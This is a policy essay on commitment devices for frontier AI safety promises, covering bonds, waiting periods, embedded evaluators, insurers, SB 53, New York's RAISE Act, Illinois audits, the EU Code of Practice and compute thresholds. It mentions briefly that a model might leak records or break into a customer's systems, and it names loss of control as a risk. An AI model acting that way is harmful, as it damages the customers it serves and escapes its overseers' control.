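Staff can also speak out themselves. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticize a company, and Anthropic promises not to use them to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If it does use such an agreement, people are allowed to reveal that it exists. This protects criticism, but it doesn't allow anyone to publish confidential evidence.

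In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people who could compare a full Risk Report with the public one. It had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 people. Zvi puts the headcount at about 5,300 in September, so 200 would be under 4 percent of staff. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, and it would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet, but the change shows that a developer can weaken a safeguard while protecting its secrets.

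### What a securities filing adds

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly listed shares can sue the company if its registration statement misstated an important fact or misleadingly left one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This makes Anthropic's 2026 prospectus better evidence than most of what developers publish about themselves.

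For example, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", before the delay to its next model became news on 30 November. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, suspects the company of presenting the delay for publicity. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because lying about it in a prospectus would have been legally dangerous, although investors couldn't check the dates.

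Liability under Section 11 depends on whether a registration statement was accurate when it took effect. If Anthropic had said that it had delayed a training run when it hadn't, the statement would have been false. If it had sincerely said that it intended to pause at some threshold and changed its mind two years later, the original statement would still have been true. Section 11 therefore punishes lying but doesn't solve the problem of time inconsistency, in which a developer makes a sincere promise and later finds it too expensive to keep.

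Anthropic has also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. CBS News reported that it also warned that its safeguards might not keep up with its models. An investor who sued the company for pausing, or for not pausing, would have to explain why these warnings were not enough.

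Investors are poorly placed to enforce a safety promise, because they recover damages for a fall in the share price, and a profitable breach may raise it. The threat of a shareholder suit therefore weakens as the developer's gain from breaking its promise grows.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In a listed corporation of this kind, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of its shares can also sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public good. That threshold is low for a company of Anthropic's size, but Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People endangered by a model who own no shares can't bring such a case.

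### Slower changes and outside vetoes

A developer could promise that any change weakening its framework will take effect only after a set delay, say 90 days from publication. If Anthropic had followed such a rule in 2025, the narrower insider standard it published on 14 May would have applied from 12 August. To launch Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard or openly break its promise. Under the same rule, the higher threshold for automated research, published on 8 July 2026, would have applied from 6 October, and Anthropic would have had to judge its August risk report by the older wording.

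The waiting period gives employees time to object or resign, and legislators time to hold a hearing. It does a developer little harm if the change is good but not urgent. But Anthropic issued four new versions between the start of April and early July 2026, so with a 90-day wait it would have had two or three versions pending at once from late April to late August. It would probably have had to bundle its changes, which might have been an improvement.

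Someone would also have to decide which changes count as weakening, since a single edit can broaden a threshold in one way and narrow it in another. The developer could apply the waiting period to every change except those that an outsider certifies as stricter. The waiting period would also have to apply to its own repeal. Otherwise, the board could abolish it on Monday and weaken a threshold on Tuesday, giving the public only one day's notice.

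Anthropic could bind itself more firmly by giving the Trust a veto, so that changes require its consent rather than only consultation. It already requires the Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument. Requiring a supermajority of the board, such as two-thirds, would do less, because it helps only if more than a third of the directors are independent enough to oppose a change.

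Whoever holds the veto is in the position of Schelling's third party, so it matters what the developer could offer or threaten them with. A trustee who owns no shares is harder to tempt than a director who owns some, but a trustee without technical staff may be easier to persuade, because almost everything they know about the danger comes from the people asking for permission.

### How large a bond would have to be

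A developer could post a bond with a third party and forfeit the money if it breaks a stated promise. Suppose the developer would gain 6 by skipping a promised pause, and inspectors catch half of all breaches. If the bond is B, the developer can expect to lose B/2 by cheating. It therefore keeps its promise only if B/2 is greater than 6, so the bond must be larger than 12.

To deter cheating, the bond has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, so better inspection reduces the money needed. Suppose the chance of detection is one half. If the gain grows tenfold, from 6 to 60, the bond must be larger than 120. A developer that had posted only 12 would expect to lose 6 by cheating and would gain 60.

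| Chance of catching a breach | Bond must exceed, for a gain of 6 | Bond must exceed, for a gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 600 |
| 50% | 12 | 120 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 67 |
| 100% | 6 | 60 |

Embarrassment replaces a smaller share of the bond as the gain grows. If being caught also brings the developer embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 2, as breaking the promise did in the pause example, the bond needed at 50 percent detection falls from 12 to 10. After the gain has grown, the same embarrassment lowers the bond only from 120 to 118.

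A large bond is expensive even for a developer that never cheats. If money earns 5 percentage points more a year in the business than in escrow, a bond of 120 costs the developer 6 a year. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer 10 percent of the time, cheating raises the chance of losing the bond by only 40 percentage points, so the bond must exceed 15 to deter cheating for a gain of 6, and 150 for a gain of 60. An honest developer would lose an average of 15 on the bond of 150, which is more than the 10 it gained in the pause example by being believed.

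A bond made of shares rises in value with the company. Suppose breaching a commitment would raise Anthropic's share price by 20 percent, and the founders have placed a third of their shares in escrow. If they breach it, they have a 50 percent chance of losing the escrowed shares, so on average they keep five-sixths of their holdings, with each share worth 1.2 times as much. Since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1, they gain nothing. Escrowing any larger fraction deters the breach, whether the company is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. One weakness is that charities would bear most of the loss, because the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.

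The escrow agreement also has to specify who gets any forfeited money. A rival or campaign group that stood to collect it would watch closely but might invent breaches. An escrow holder that gains nothing has no reason to invent breaches but little reason to look for them. It seems safer to pay inspectors a fixed fee and send any forfeited money to a recipient that neither they nor the holder controls.

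Even then, a bond suits only promises that an arbitrator can judge, such as "We will publish a report within six months." OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would lead to a long dispute in which the developer would have the best-informed witnesses.

### Contracts with suppliers, customers and insurers

Anthropic's existing cloud contracts discourage a pause, since pausing would hardly reduce what it owes under them. A developer could negotiate a clause that defers some payments during a safety pause. Unlike devices that penalize a breach, this clause would lower the cost of keeping the promise. If it saved the developer 2, the gain from a breach would fall from 6 to 4, and the bond needed at a 50 percent chance of detection would fall from 12 to 8. The cloud company would charge for the option and would want a third party to certify that the developer had paused for safety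 reasons rather than because of weak demand.

Customers could demand the right to cancel if a developer weakens its framework, but they would have to care enough to use it. An insurer has a more direct interest because it pays when something goes wrong. It could inspect safeguards before agreeing to cover a model and raise the premium if the developer loosened them. This would work best for moderate harms, such as a model leaking records or breaking into a customer's systems. No insurer could cover the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. Insurers also would not pay out if a developer broke a promise but caused no damage.

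*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, considers what could make Anthropic postpone a training run: the company's own policy, its customers, its computing suppliers, its public shareholders or the Trust. It dismisses all but the Trust. That seems right for the contracts as they stand, but a supplier or customer could hold a developer to a promise if the contract gave it a reason to.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

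Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. These terms are a clear improvement on those for the assessment METR published in November, which let Anthropic redact anything.

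Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators receives more information and can publish without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

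Evaluators embedded in a company could check promises that nobody else can, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Safety research is exempt from the wait. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research, and that nobody has promised to log which jobs used the model. An embedded evaluator could read such a log and publish a one-line verdict without revealing secrets.

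In the bond example, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 percent cut the necessary bond from 12 to 6.7. But Anthropic has posted no bond, so a breach that METR discovers would mainly embarrass the company, which might accept that when the gain is ten times larger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Banks can't remove those inspectors, but Anthropic chose and invited METR, and no law yet requires it to keep giving METR access. Amodei wants Congress to pass such a law, which would take the decision away from the company.

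### Binding oneself to a mistaken rule

A commitment device strong enough to stop a developer from abandoning a safety rule can also stop it from correcting a mistaken one. Suppose a pause sacrifices 6 units of benefit. If the threshold that triggers it is well drawn, the pause prevents 20 units of harm, for a net benefit of 14. If the threshold is mistaken, the pause prevents no harm and the 6 units are lost. If m is the chance of a mistake, forcing the developer to pause does more good than letting it continue when 14(1 − m) > 6m, or when m is below 70 percent. Binding a developer to a rule that is probably wrong can therefore make sense if the danger is serious enough. If the pause sacrificed 60 units to prevent the same harm, binding the developer would never make sense.

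Detailed rules are the riskiest to lock in. In 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be too strict. Its best tests were changing so often that asking the board to approve each one beforehand had become impractical. It later concluded that a fixed list of controls for future models was also too rigid. An escrow agreement built around the 2023 tests would have paid engineers to keep running them even after they had found better tests.

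Detailed rules are the easiest to enforce, but they go out of date sooner. An arbitrator can tell whether a developer ran a named test, but can't easily tell whether it made a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Developers could partly avoid this conflict by binding themselves to procedures, which go out of date more slowly than tests. For example, a developer could post a bond on a promise not to release a model until an independent evaluator has published an opinion of it, whatever tests are then in use.

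The agreement also needs a way out that the developer doesn't control. An outside panel might release the developer from a rule it finds mistaken, or the developer might override the rule and accept a penalty, as Lohmann's government could. A panel is better when the gain from a breach is growing, because a penalty that once deterred a breach may no longer be large enough.

A fixed expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but the developer could wait for it. Under a rolling term, the developer instead extends its promise by another year each January, so at least a year always remains. If it declines to renew, everyone knows a full year before the promise lapses. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can handle grows about tenfold in a year, so even one year may be a long term for a detailed rule.

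## Laws that hold developers to standards they wrote themselves

Bonds and waiting periods are voluntary, and most developers have adopted neither. A government can, however, make a developer's existing promises binding without writing new ones. Under such laws, the developer decides what goes into its safety framework, and the state can penalize it for not following that framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and the European Union combines the same idea with some minimum requirements.

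*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives two reasons for this approach: companies have much of the relevant expertise, and a government that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones. So the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

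These laws fine a developer for breaking its promise, on top of anything else it loses by doing so. This makes the promise more credible if the fine is large enough and the developer can't avoid it by changing the promise first.

### California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

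These large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 doesn't specify how low a threshold must be or what should happen when a model crosses it. Before or when it releases a new model, a developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and outsiders' role in them.

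A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It needs no approval and doesn't have to give advance notice. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", so a developer might decide that a small loosening needs no explanation.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Violations include missing a required publication, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

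SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. Because departing from the framework now breaks the law, an employee who sees a breach can report it, with legal protection, to someone with the power to act, which Anthropic's internal reporting channels don't offer.

### New York and Illinois

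The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies as SB 53 and has the same 30-day rule for amending frameworks, and neither law requires approval for amendments. A framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail", so the state has slightly more grounds to object to a vague one. The Attorney General can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The March amendment lowered these penalties from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

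New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, and the law suggests it might require developers to send it their frameworks. California's Attorney General has no such power under SB 53.

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks, the first such requirement in any state, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors' full reports will go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

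### The European Union

The EU AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Even for companies that sign, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states.

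Developers still write their own frameworks under the Code, but it has stricter requirements for the contents than SB 53 does. The framework must be "state-of-the-art". For the main risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also outline the safeguards each level would require and estimate when the developer's models will pass the next level. Outlining safeguards in advance is close to what Anthropic promised until 2025, when it dropped its commitment to define each standard before it was needed. The requirement would also partly address the problem OpenAI faced when Astra reached the Critical level before the company had specified the safeguards, although the Code requires only a "high-level description" of them.

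A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. When it changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. It doesn't need the Office's approval for the change. The signatory can limit what it publishes to a summary, and has to publish that only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

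The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, or order a recall. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
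| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| After a change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same | Give it to the AI Office, with reasons, within five business days (under the Code) |
| Approval of the change | None | None | None |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, alongside a new office | European Commission |
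| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### A threshold weakened a week before release

Suppose a developer's framework requires strong filters on any model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. In early 2027 the developer finishes a model that can do this, but the filters need another month. On 1 March it rewrites the threshold to cover only help with entirely new weapons, and on 8 March it releases the model.

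California law allows this rewrite. The developer must comply with its own framework, but that framework no longer requires the filters by 8 March, when customers get the model. The developer has until 31 March, 23 days later, to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

The release report, which is due by 8 March and must summarize the risk assessment, would probably reveal the change sooner. If the developer wrote that the model was below its threshold without mentioning that it had moved the threshold a week earlier, the Attorney General could argue that the report was misleading. The case would be stronger if the old framework were still on the company's website. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the company to publish everything at once.

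The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a misleading report and another $1 million for a missed deadline, but nothing for weakening the threshold. If the developer had already used the model internally in February in a way the old framework prohibited, rewriting the framework wouldn't undo that breach. And if it justified the change by citing new evidence when the real reason was the launch date, that could be a false statement, though an outsider could hardly prove it without internal messages or an employee willing to report it.

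New York's law gives the same result, except that a developer with an earlier violation could face a $3 million penalty for each new one. The state's new office might have received the rewritten framework if it had made a rule requiring developers to submit it, but the Act doesn't mention a power to reject a framework. An Illinois auditor in 2028 would check the developer against its current framework and might find nothing wrong.

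The developer would have more trouble in Europe. The Code requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, which would rule out a rewrite on 1 March. But this deadline appears in the rules for creating a framework and not in those for updating one, so the developer could argue that it doesn't apply. The developer would still have to give the AI Office the new framework by 8 March, and would normally give it a report by the same day arguing in detail that the model's risks were acceptable.

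The Office could then ask why a model that needed filters in February was safe without them in March, and whether a framework with the new threshold was still state of the art. If the Commission concluded that the company had breached the Act, it could fine the company or order a recall. The European regulator could therefore do more about the change than California's, although the European public might learn less about it.

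Anthropic similarly narrowed its insider standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. It published the change and a reason, so it would have satisfied SB 53's amendment rule with more than four weeks to spare.

A developer could close the gap in California's law in its own framework. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer updates it, and requires the developer to follow the framework. If the developer's framework had required a 90-day wait before weaker rules took effect, releasing the model on 8 March without the filters would have been a violation. SB 53 therefore lets developers make their commitments legally binding, but only those that want to bind themselves will do so, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

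### The fine and the revenue from an earlier release

The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $90 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's largest fine for one violation, in 16 minutes. New York's $3 million fine equals 48 minutes of revenue, and the $30 million fine in an earlier version of New York's law would have equaled about eight hours.

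It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company gains by releasing a model early. At $90 million a day, Anthropic's revenue is about $1.9 billion over three weeks. If a new model raised that revenue by 5 percent, releasing it three weeks early would bring in about $95 million more, before the cost of serving customers. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $190 million to cancel that gain. The state could allege several violations, but it would need about 190, each fined at the maximum, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them.

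The European maximum fine is 3 percent of a year's turnover. That is 11 days' revenue, or about $1.05 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. But the Commission calculates the limit from the previous financial year, so although the fine grows with the company, it lags behind the gain from a breach when the company is growing fast. If revenue grows tenfold in a year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is about one day of current revenue, or roughly $99 million at Anthropic's rate. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the company could expect to lose less than $50 million in fines and gain $95 million by cheating.

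Besides any fine, a lawsuit by a state would produce documents, headlines and worried customers, and perhaps a claim from investors if the company is listed. These laws also let a court decide whether a developer has broken its word, which the developer and its critics could previously argue about indefinitely. That may add far more than $1 million to the cost of a breach, depending on whether customers and staff care.

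### Delays and attempts to override the states

There has been little time for enforcement, and no fine appears to have been announced under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models. In February 2026, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought it was too soon to judge its effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In Europe, companies had a year to prepare between the start of the rules and the start of enforcement, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. New York's law was enacted in December 2025 and would originally have applied 90 days later, but the March amendment postponed it to 2027.

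The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law under its own terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as opposing state rules for frontier AI, even as state bills converge on published safety frameworks.

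Developers have also asked for federal rules that would replace the states'. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed putting the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and barring states from adding their own. In October, a draft bill by Anthropic that would also have overridden some state laws reached the press. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company would support overriding state laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft contained no such standard. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state powers.

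In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request is some evidence against the view that companies support regulation only to weaken it, although OpenAI had opposed earlier California legislation.

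As long as Congress might replace these laws, developers' promises are somewhat less credible than the laws' text implies. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to rely on a rival's framework has to guess whether anyone will be able to enforce it in 2028.

### Do penalties make developers promise less?

A common objection to these laws is that they punish the wrong companies. A developer that publishes a strict framework can break the law by missing one of its own targets, while one with a vague framework has little to breach, so lawyers at both will recommend vague wording. If the objection is right, frameworks should have become weaker around the time the laws arrived.

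| Date | Laws | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | OpenAI's new version relies on "sufficiently minimize" and adds a competitor clause |
| August 2025 | EU rules begin to apply | xAI publishes a final framework without some thresholds from its draft |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Google DeepMind deletes a line making its safeguards depend on others' |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
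| February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts its law | Anthropic makes its automated-research threshold harder to cross |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | |

Anthropic's February rewrite fits the objection best, since it came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite seven months before California enacted the law, and he and the company gave other reasons for it. OpenAI had already loosened its own wording five months before the law was enacted.

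The fine is also too small for liability to be a likely main cause. The prospect of a pause lasting years gave Anthropic a much better reason to rewrite its old promise than a possible $1 million penalty did. The penalty could matter more if the company feared the publicity of a lawsuit, but publicly retreating from a promise brings bad publicity too.

Anthropic's procedural promises, such as the one to publish regular Risk Reports, stayed specific in the rewrite while its substantive ones became weaker. Competition explains this pattern better than fear of liability does, because publishing a report on time doesn't let a rival get ahead. If Anthropic had been acting out of fear of liability, it would probably have avoided precise promises, which are the easiest for a prosecutor to enforce.

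Liability may also have given companies a reason to keep their enforceable commitments modest. A company that keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its safety policy, as Anthropic does where the two differ, can put its more ambitious commitments in the policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers claims about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear, including in the safety policy. But, like securities law, the ban doesn't cover a sincere promise that the company later drops.

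Even if the objection is right and penalties lead some companies to promise less, much of what the public loses would have been worth little. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a believed promise to pause and lose 12 by pausing. If a large penalty would force it to pause, it would end up with 10 − 12 = −2, so it makes no promise. Without the penalty, it would make the promise and later break it, so anyone who knew these figures would have no reason to rely on it.

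The loss is more serious when a company would honestly try but might fail. A developer with an 80 percent chance of finishing a security system by June might publish the date if missing it would only be embarrassing, but not if it could be fined. It can still publish the date by calling it a goal, as Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Regulators could help by treating missed goals differently from broken promises.

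Such laws could also limit the advantage of vagueness by requiring a minimum of substance. A developer in California can satisfy much of SB 53 by clearly describing a weak approach. The EU's Code leaves less room for this because it requires developers to define measurable risk levels and outline safeguards.

### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that fell behind.

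*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers, so the program seems to have given some companies a better reputation than they had earned. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used later data, accounted for companies' choice of whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

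By contrast, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI developers are similar, voluntary frameworks will work better against the theft of a developer's model weights than against a stranger's use of its model to make a weapon.

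In the 2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. The pollution studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use data from before this change, so they don't show whether it helped. Certification confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, but a plant can follow its procedures and still pollute. The Illinois audits will have the same limitation, since they will check whether a developer follows its framework, however weak the framework is.

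The nuclear industry's experience is more encouraging. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants with teams that include staff from other operators. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades privately to the industry's chief executives, so those who run their plants badly are embarrassed in front of their peers. Poor grades can also make insurance more expensive.

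INPO had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Most operators at the time were local monopolies, so they could show each other their weaknesses without losing customers. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers face a similar risk to some extent, but they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn valuable secrets.

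Peer pressure didn't always work even with these advantages. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's two top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO took its complaints to the owner's board. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General fine a developer that departs from its framework, but it doesn't let the Attorney General take the model off the market.

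## Thresholds set by governments

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because it had its own rules and judged whether the plant met them. A government could do the same for AI with thresholds whose content developers don't control. The laws in California, New York and Illinois specify which companies have duties, but they mostly enforce thresholds that developers write themselves.

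| | Self-set threshold | Outside-set threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer | A legislature or an agency |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed it | The developer, sometimes with evaluators it invites | An agency, or testers the agency approves |
| Who can change it, and how fast | The developer's board or chief executive, within days | An agency in months, or a legislature in years |
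| What a breach costs | Embarrassment, and perhaps some staff and customers | Fines, a blocked release or a recall |
| Whether it binds rivals | No | Yes, as far as the government's power reaches |

Developers' main excuse for retreating from their commitments is that a careful company acting alone falls behind. A rule that also binds rivals weakens that excuse. It may also allow cooperation that companies can't safely arrange themselves, since competitors who privately agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination on the pace of AI are "legally challenging" and need government support.

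Developers can change their thresholds faster than governments can. At the pace METR measured, the length of task a model can handle grows about a hundredfold in two years, and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares legislators to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But that slowness also prevents a legislature from quietly weakening a threshold a week before a model's release.

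### Handing the decision to someone else

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, gave the classic economic argument for delegation. As in Lohmann's later model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. People therefore correctly expect lower inflation. The banker already prefers low inflation, so they don't have to keep a promise against their own wishes.

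The drawback is that after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices, the banker keeps inflation down by letting employment swing more than the public would like. Rogoff therefore concluded that the best banker cares more about inflation than society does, but not infinitely more.

A variation on the pause example shows both effects. Suppose a pause means a loss of 6 and prevents harm of size h, which everyone learns only when the decision is due. Beforehand, people's trust is worth 2 if they are sure of a pause, and proportionately less if they expect one only in some cases. The best plan is to pause whenever the combined benefit, h + 2, is more than 6, which means whenever h is above 4. But when the decision is due, the developer already has whatever trust it was going to get, so even if it cares fully about the harm, it pauses only when h is above 6.

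A regulator that treats every harm as 1.5 times its true size would order a pause when 1.5h is above 6, which means when h is above 4. This is the best plan, and it requires no promises. The regulator does worse if the cost of a pause turns out to be unusually high.

| Cost of a pause | Best plan pauses if harm is above | Developer pauses above | Regulator pauses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
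| 12 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

A pause might do damage of 18 during a wave of cyberattacks, when defenders need the new model to repair their software. If all sizes of harm are equally likely, the expected loss grows with the square of the error. The developer is always off by 2, while the regulator is off by 4 in the last row, so the regulator's expected loss there is four times the developer's. If pauses do damage of either 6 or 18, this regulator is the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of pauses do the greater damage. Where such pauses are more common, a milder regulator would do better.

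Delegation works only if the government can't take the decision back when a pause becomes expensive. That's why many countries give central bankers long fixed terms. If a president could dismiss the head of an AI agency on the day of a decision, the president would still largely control that decision.

### What a computing threshold picks out now

Legislators favor thresholds based on training compute because a company can calculate the number of operations before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, and California and New York use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model.

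The same amount of computing produces increasingly capable models. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, developers make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. At that rate, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient in three years.

| Threshold | A run of this size in late 2026 is worth, with 2023 algorithms | Operations needed in late 2026 to match a 2023 model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
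| 10²⁵ (EU) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁶ (US) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. GPT-4 was one of the strongest models available when EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. A model trained at the European threshold today is therefore comparable to one trained with 2023 methods and more than 13 times GPT-4's computing power. A new model no better than GPT-4 would fall far below the threshold.

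Training runs have grown too. If the largest runs tripled each year from GPT-4's size, they now use about 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A model at the European threshold would need less than 2 percent of that, and one at the American threshold less than a fifth. Duties legislators designed for the leading companies may therefore now cover several companies well behind them.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, and it will cover more and more small developers. If the aim is to cover only the frontier, the threshold should rise, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

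Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a system's capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that capability increasingly comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. They warn that training-compute thresholds may soon be out of date and may be hard for regulators to update. They would rather regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. California already does some of this with its revenue test. But a rule about companies only determines who has duties, so someone still has to decide when a particular model needs stronger safeguards.

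Computing power seems more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which safeguards to impose. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models are tested unnecessarily, which is a much less serious mistake than imposing the wrong safeguards. However, a threshold that is too high would still miss dangerous models.

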